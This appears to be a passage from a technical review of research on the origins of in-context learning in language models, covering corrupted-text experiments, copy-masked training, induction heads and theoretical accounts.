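The corrupted tokens came where an earlier phrase should have helped predict the next token, but the noise made that phrase useless. A model trained on such text may learn that when a pattern starts to recur, the next token will probably be nonsense. It would then do badly on a prompt full of solved examples because it had learned not to continue patterns, rather than because it had lost the source of its in-context learning ability.

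Models can learn to avoid repetition even without noise. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) excluded from the training objective any tokens that the model could predict by copying, and the model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on.

The long-range condition partly answers this objection. Its noise also fell where earlier text would have helped, but the average loss was 17.5 percent instead of 51.1. If any noise of this kind taught models to ignore context, the two losses should be closer. But this condition left the parallel phrases intact, so the models could still learn that recurring patterns are reliable. The comparison therefore tests whether noise taught models to ignore distant text in general, but not whether it taught them to ignore recurring patterns.

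In the copying task, each example's output repeats its input, so a model has to infer this pattern and apply it to a new string.

| Model | Clean text | Random noise | Parallel phrases corrupted | Same, repeats spared | Other long-range dependency corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.5 | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 29.6 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 41.0 | 46.6 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 31.0 |
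| GPT-2 XL | 29.4 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 23.5 |

The models' ability to copy fell by an average of 81.8 percent even when the researchers left exact repeats in the training text. Chen and colleagues conclude that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another, so training on grammatical patterns, for example, also helps them copy. But the same drop would occur if the models had learned to rely less on context in general.

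The last column gives reason to doubt the results for the two smaller models. Corrupting long-range tokens that belonged to no parallel structure cut the copying score by 85 percent in GPT-2 Small and 87 percent in GPT-2 Medium, although the parallel phrases were still there to learn from. In Large and XL, the same corruption cut it by only 24 and 20 percent, compared with 68 and 81 percent for corrupting parallel phrases. The larger models are therefore better evidence for the paper's explanation, even though their overall losses are smaller.

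### Whether losing the ability shows where it came from

All of these models could learn from prompts before the experiment began. Training them further on damaged text shows what can take that ability away, or perhaps what maintains it, but can't directly show how it first arose.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, give an example of how misleading such a loss can be. They took Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights pre-trained mostly on English, and continued its pre-training on Basque text. They then tested it with prompts that used lists of numbers or letters and no instruction, such as three lists each followed by its largest number, then a fourth list. The score fell from 44.7 to 20.1 percent, below the roughly 31 percent expected from picking an item from each list at random. When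 a fifth of the text was English, the score was 43.4 percent, although both versions predicted Basque text about equally well.

Elhady and colleagues attribute the loss to the sudden change in the training text, so their results don't show that models learn to find the largest number in a list because their training text is in English. By the thousandth step, the weights had moved 15 times as far without English in the mix as with it. Including English in only the first tenth of training prevented most of the loss. Llama 3.1, a newer model that already predicted Basque well, lost almost nothing when trained on Basque alone.

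Chen and colleagues' random-noise condition guards against part of this problem because it changes the same number of tokens. But noise that always falls on predictable patterns could still move the weights further than scattered noise does. Measuring how far the weights moved in each condition, as Elhady and colleagues did, would show whether a larger shift accounts for some of the difference.

It is also unclear what "source" means here. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) classes parallel structure as a form of in-context learning, related to people's tendency to repeat sentence structures they have just heard. On that view, a model that uses "mortality rates again in 2015" to predict the year in a later phrase is already learning from an example in its context. The experiment then shows that a model that loses this everyday skill also gets worse at formal lists of solved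 examples. This finding is plausible and useful, but it doesn't explain where the everyday skill comes from.

Training new models from scratch on text without parallel structures would be a more direct test. Chen and colleagues say this would have been the ideal experiment, but they couldn't afford it.

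## Other evidence on where in-context learning comes from

The best-known rival explanation is that most in-context learning may come from induction heads, components of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued for this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose an article has mentioned Ada Lovelace, and the latest token is a second "Ada":

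1. At every position, the first head stores which token came just before. The position of "Lovelace" therefore holds the information that "Ada" preceded it.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a position that "Ada" preceded, and finds "Lovelace".
3. The induction head makes "Lovelace" more probable as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. Olsson and colleagues suggested that heads in large models also match loosely, so a new film review could lead the model to a similar earlier review and its label.

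Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase in which in-context learning also improved sharply. Changing the network's design shifted both events together, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by its accuracy when given solved examples.

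Later work connects induction heads to exact repetition in the training text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads' formation depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur and how reliably the first token predicts the second. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the heads in a 14-million-parameter model to highly repetitive training samples, some of which look like garbage.

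Induction heads and parallel structures are partly compatible explanations of in-context learning, since induction heads are a mechanism and parallel structures are a pattern in text. A model might well form induction heads that match text loosely by learning from parallel phrases. The explanations conflict over whether exact repetition is the main source of in-context learning.

### Training a model without the reward for copying

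Şahin and colleagues tested the role of repetition by training models from scratch, in work they first posted in November 2025 and later revised. Their main models had one billion weights. One trained normally, while the other got no credit for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied. It minimised

−(1/|*U*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs only over *U*, the positions that still count. A position doesn't count if its token and the one before it have already appeared together, in that order, in the same context window. If "mortality rates" occurs twice, the second "rates" doesn't count. If "in 2015" comes first and "in 2013" later, "2013" does count, because the pair is new. The model still reads all the text. This masking, as researchers call it, covered 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

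To measure copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. By the end of training, the masked model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the normal model's. The number of masked tokens doesn't explain the gap. After 5,000 steps, a model with the same number of tokens masked at random scored 93.5 percent, close to the normal model's 93.7, while the masked model scored 13.3.

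The researchers then gave the models 34 tasks that require generating an answer instead of copying it from the input, such as naming a country's capital. With five solved examples per prompt, the normal model averaged 20.6 percent, and the masked model, which had lost two-thirds of its ability to copy, averaged 19.5. Scores on most tasks also rose between one example and five, so the models were not simply recalling the answers.

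In tasks with few possible answers, the correct one often appears among the examples, so a model can score by repeating it. Şahin and colleagues reran the tasks without any example that shared the test item's answer. The normal model's score fell to 15.1 percent, and the masked model's rose to 22.1 percent. Each table cell gives the score with ordinary prompts, then the score when no example has the target answer.

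| Tasks | Normal training | Repeats masked | Similar tokens masked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 / 25.7 | 27.3 / 31.7 | 15.3 / 19.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 / 30.3 | 39.8 / 39.9 | 18.3 / 18.3 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 / 12.4 | 18.8 / 21.4 | 10.0 / 12.9 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 / 4.3 | 6.1 / 6.1 | 7.9 / 7.9 |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2 / 4.7 | 9.4 / 18.1 | 0.4 / 1.1 |
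| All 34 | 20.6 / 15.1 | 19.5 / 22.1 | 10.9 / 12.8 |

The masked model's seven-point lead when the examples omit the target answer probably overstates its ability. Sentiment classification normally has two labels, so if the correct one is left out, all five examples carry the wrong one. A model will then do well if it avoids labels it has already seen, even without understanding the review, and will fail if it copies them. Masked training encourages this avoidance because, when a token recurs, the model gets credit only for continuations that differ from the earlier ones. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, the masked model's sentiment score rose from 28.8 to 86.7 percent when the correct label was missing from the examples. Avoidance probably explains the rise, since removing useful examples would not normally help so much.

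The second and fourth rows are better evidence because the correct answer rarely appears among the examples and the two scores are almost the same. The masked model formed past tenses correctly 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for the normal model, and plurals 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent. These tasks resemble the verb-form task that Chen and colleagues used, and suppressing copying did not reduce accuracy on them.

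But it greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary classification, where the labels do appear in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 64.6 to 17.4 percent on sentiment and from 32.7 to 5.6 percent on sorting news stories by topic. Copying may therefore matter a good deal for prompts like the film-review example, at least in models of this size.

The result held on average in the 2.8-billion-weight models. With ordinary prompts, the masked model scored 25.2 percent across all the tasks and the normal model scored 23.0 percent. Two more runs of the smaller models, with different random starting points, showed similar patterns.

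### What the result means for parallel structures

The masking experiment supports Chen's conclusion that repetition doesn't fully explain in-context learning, because removing the reward for exact repeats only slightly reduced the model's performance on tasks that require new answers.

Şahin's design also avoids two weaknesses of training an existing model further on corrupted text. It starts from random weights, so it shows an ability forming instead of disappearing. It leaves the text intact, so the model isn't trained to complete familiar patterns with nonsense.

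But it doesn't test parallel structures directly. The mask removes credit only for repeated pairs of tokens, so the model still learns from "in 2015" and "in 2013", or from two sentences with the same grammar. The ability that remained could come from these patterns or from something else.

The stricter variant comes a little closer. It masks a token if it completes a pair similar to an earlier one, with both tokens having a cosine similarity above 0.3 to their counterparts. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the vectors that represent the tokens. If the model represents years similarly, the "2013" in "in 2013" would be masked after "in 2015". This variant masked 52.5 percent of tokens and lowered copying by 89 percent. Average accuracy with ordinary prompts fell to 10.9 percent, about half the normal level.

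Chen's hypothesis predicts a fall like this, but excluding more than half of the training text from the loss would also be expected to cause one. Training a model with 52.5 percent of tokens masked at random would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this. Translation improved under the stricter mask, so performance didn't fall on every task.

### Whether induction heads mark the start of the ability

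In normal training, 12 of the model's 128 attention heads came to match repeated tokens strongly, most of them suddenly. In the masked model, only one head did, and it developed gradually. Yet when the prompt didn't contain the target answer, both models began to succeed at the generative tasks at about the same point in training. This is fairly strong evidence that the sudden appearance of induction heads isn't necessary for these abilities.

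Şahin and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which had mostly tracked copying. The gap between early and late tokens grew abruptly in the normal model and got worse in the masked one, although the two had similar accuracy with ordinary prompts. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the gap using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the abrupt change disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

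Other heads, called function-vector heads, may contribute more to in-context learning. They carry a representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital". They still developed in the masked model, and disabling them lowered its accuracy on the generative tasks. However, the masked model kept some ability to copy, so the experiment can't show that in-context learning would still occur without any copying.

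### When word pairs are enough

In a mathematical model, researchers can specify exactly what the training text contains. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, proved that some apparent in-context learning requires only that certain words often occur together in the training text. They used a continuous bag of words, an older language model that predicts a missing word from the other words in a sentence, ignoring their order.

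Suppose every training sentence of *S* words contains one country, its capital and some filler words, and there are *K* countries. The prompt lists *ℓ* countries with their capitals, then one more country. With a very large stock of filler words, the model names the right capital if and only if

2*ℓ* + 1 < *K*(*S* − 1)² / (*S* − 2)²

For ten countries and eight-word sentences, the right-hand side is about 13.6, so the model succeeds with up to six examples and fails with seven. It answers correctly because the last country occurred with its capital in training, not because it learns anything from the examples, and with enough extra examples that association is outweighed.

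Examples in a prompt become useful when a country is paired with both a capital and a currency. Wibisono and Wang proved that if each training sentence contains two country-capital pairs or two country-currency pairs, a prompt listing countries with their capitals makes the next country's capital a more likely completion than its currency. Two pairs of the same kind in one sentence are about the simplest parallel structure possible.

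Word order matters when the model must apply a pattern to words that never appeared in training, for example to give a word's first letter. They proved that for such tasks the model needs information about position, and that unrelated words must come in blocks instead of interrupting the pattern. They note that this agrees with Chen's finding. Their proofs show what is possible in simple artificial languages, and they state that transformers need not learn in the same way.

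### Deriving the ability from prediction alone

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, make a more general argument. Let *h*ₗ be the average uncertainty about the token at position *l* for a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, then

*h*ₗ₊₁ ≤ *h*ₗ

because having more context can't increase the average uncertainty. Any model that predicts well enough must therefore do at least as well later in a text as it did earlier. The improvement is richest when the training data mixes several sources and each text comes from only one of them. The model then has to work out which source it is reading. In one example, the sources are about Harry Potter and Willy Wonka, and induction heads help to tell them apart. Transformers trained on simple artificial sources closely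 followed the predicted curves.

The derivation is sound, but "in-context learning" here means that loss falls with more context on text like the training text. A list of solved examples is unlike most training text, and Riechers and colleagues leave such prompts for later work. Their result explains why models use context at all, but not why they can also use it in an unfamiliar format, which is the question Chen's hypothesis addresses.

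Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, do address the unfamiliar format, including prompts with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They start from the fact that a document uses a word like "she" consistently once it has a meaning. If *z* is the right assignment of meanings to labels, a perfect model's average log probability for the correct labels over *T* examples is at least

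(1/*T*) × log *p*(*z*)

If the model initially gives that assignment a probability of one in a thousand, the bound guarantees a typical probability for the correct label of at least about 50 percent over ten examples and 93 percent over a hundred. Unusual assignments, such as using "positive" for bad reviews, have a lower *p*(*z*) and need more examples to reach the same level.

Transformers trained on an artificial language with these properties acquired in-context learning. But each training document consisted of 16 paragraphs in the same logical format, so it was also full of parallel structures, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

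Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask how varied the training tasks should be. They found that heavier-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are more common, help a model identify the right task when the test differs from training, but make it generalise worse when training data is limited. Their experiments used numerical sequences, such as values that drift randomly around an average. The trade-off is hard to apply directly to natural text, which has no agreed list of tasks whose spread could be measured.

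### One route among several

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained models without any natural text. One randomly initialised model wrote short computer programs, and another learned to predict their output. The first was rewarded for programs whose output continued what the second had recently been learning. After training, the second model could use examples in its prompt to learn tasks it had never trained on, such as reversing a sequence or finding the largest item. The researchers used natural data only to choose training settings such as the learning rate.

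In-context learning therefore doesn't require human language. It may still require parallel structures, since programs with loops easily produce output that follows a template. Running Chen's detection method on that output would help test this.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo2, a model trained mainly on genomes, on 100 rules for transforming eight-bit strings, with the bits written as DNA letters. Evo2 improved steadily as the number of examples grew. This counts against the idea that in-context learning depends on something unique to language. Parallel structure could still explain the result, though, because Chen's definition applies to any sequence of tokens and genomes contain many repeated motifs.

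Wibisono and Wang's experiments with artificial sentences give the clearest evidence that parallel structures aren't always necessary. When no sentence contained more than one capital or currency pair, their model chose between the two tasks correctly only about half the time. When some filler words were more common in capital sentences and others in currency sentences, a model with word vectors of 100 numbers always chose correctly. The shared filler words had linked the capitals to one another, although no two capitals appeared in the same sentence.

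Parallel structures don't seem to be enough for in-context learning either. In another of Wibisono and Wang's experiments, every training sequence repeated the pattern set by its first few tokens. The models learned those particular patterns but couldn't continue a kind of pattern they had never seen.

Evidence from real data supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' accuracy when given correct examples with their accuracy when the answers were shuffled among those examples. Correct pairings helped models of language, genomes, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences. They made no detectable difference to a chess model and helped a music model only weakly, after many examples. Music is full of recurring phrases, so recurrence alone may not be enough to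 produce in-context learning. But these models differ in more than the structure of their data, and nobody has measured how many parallel structures each kind of data contains.
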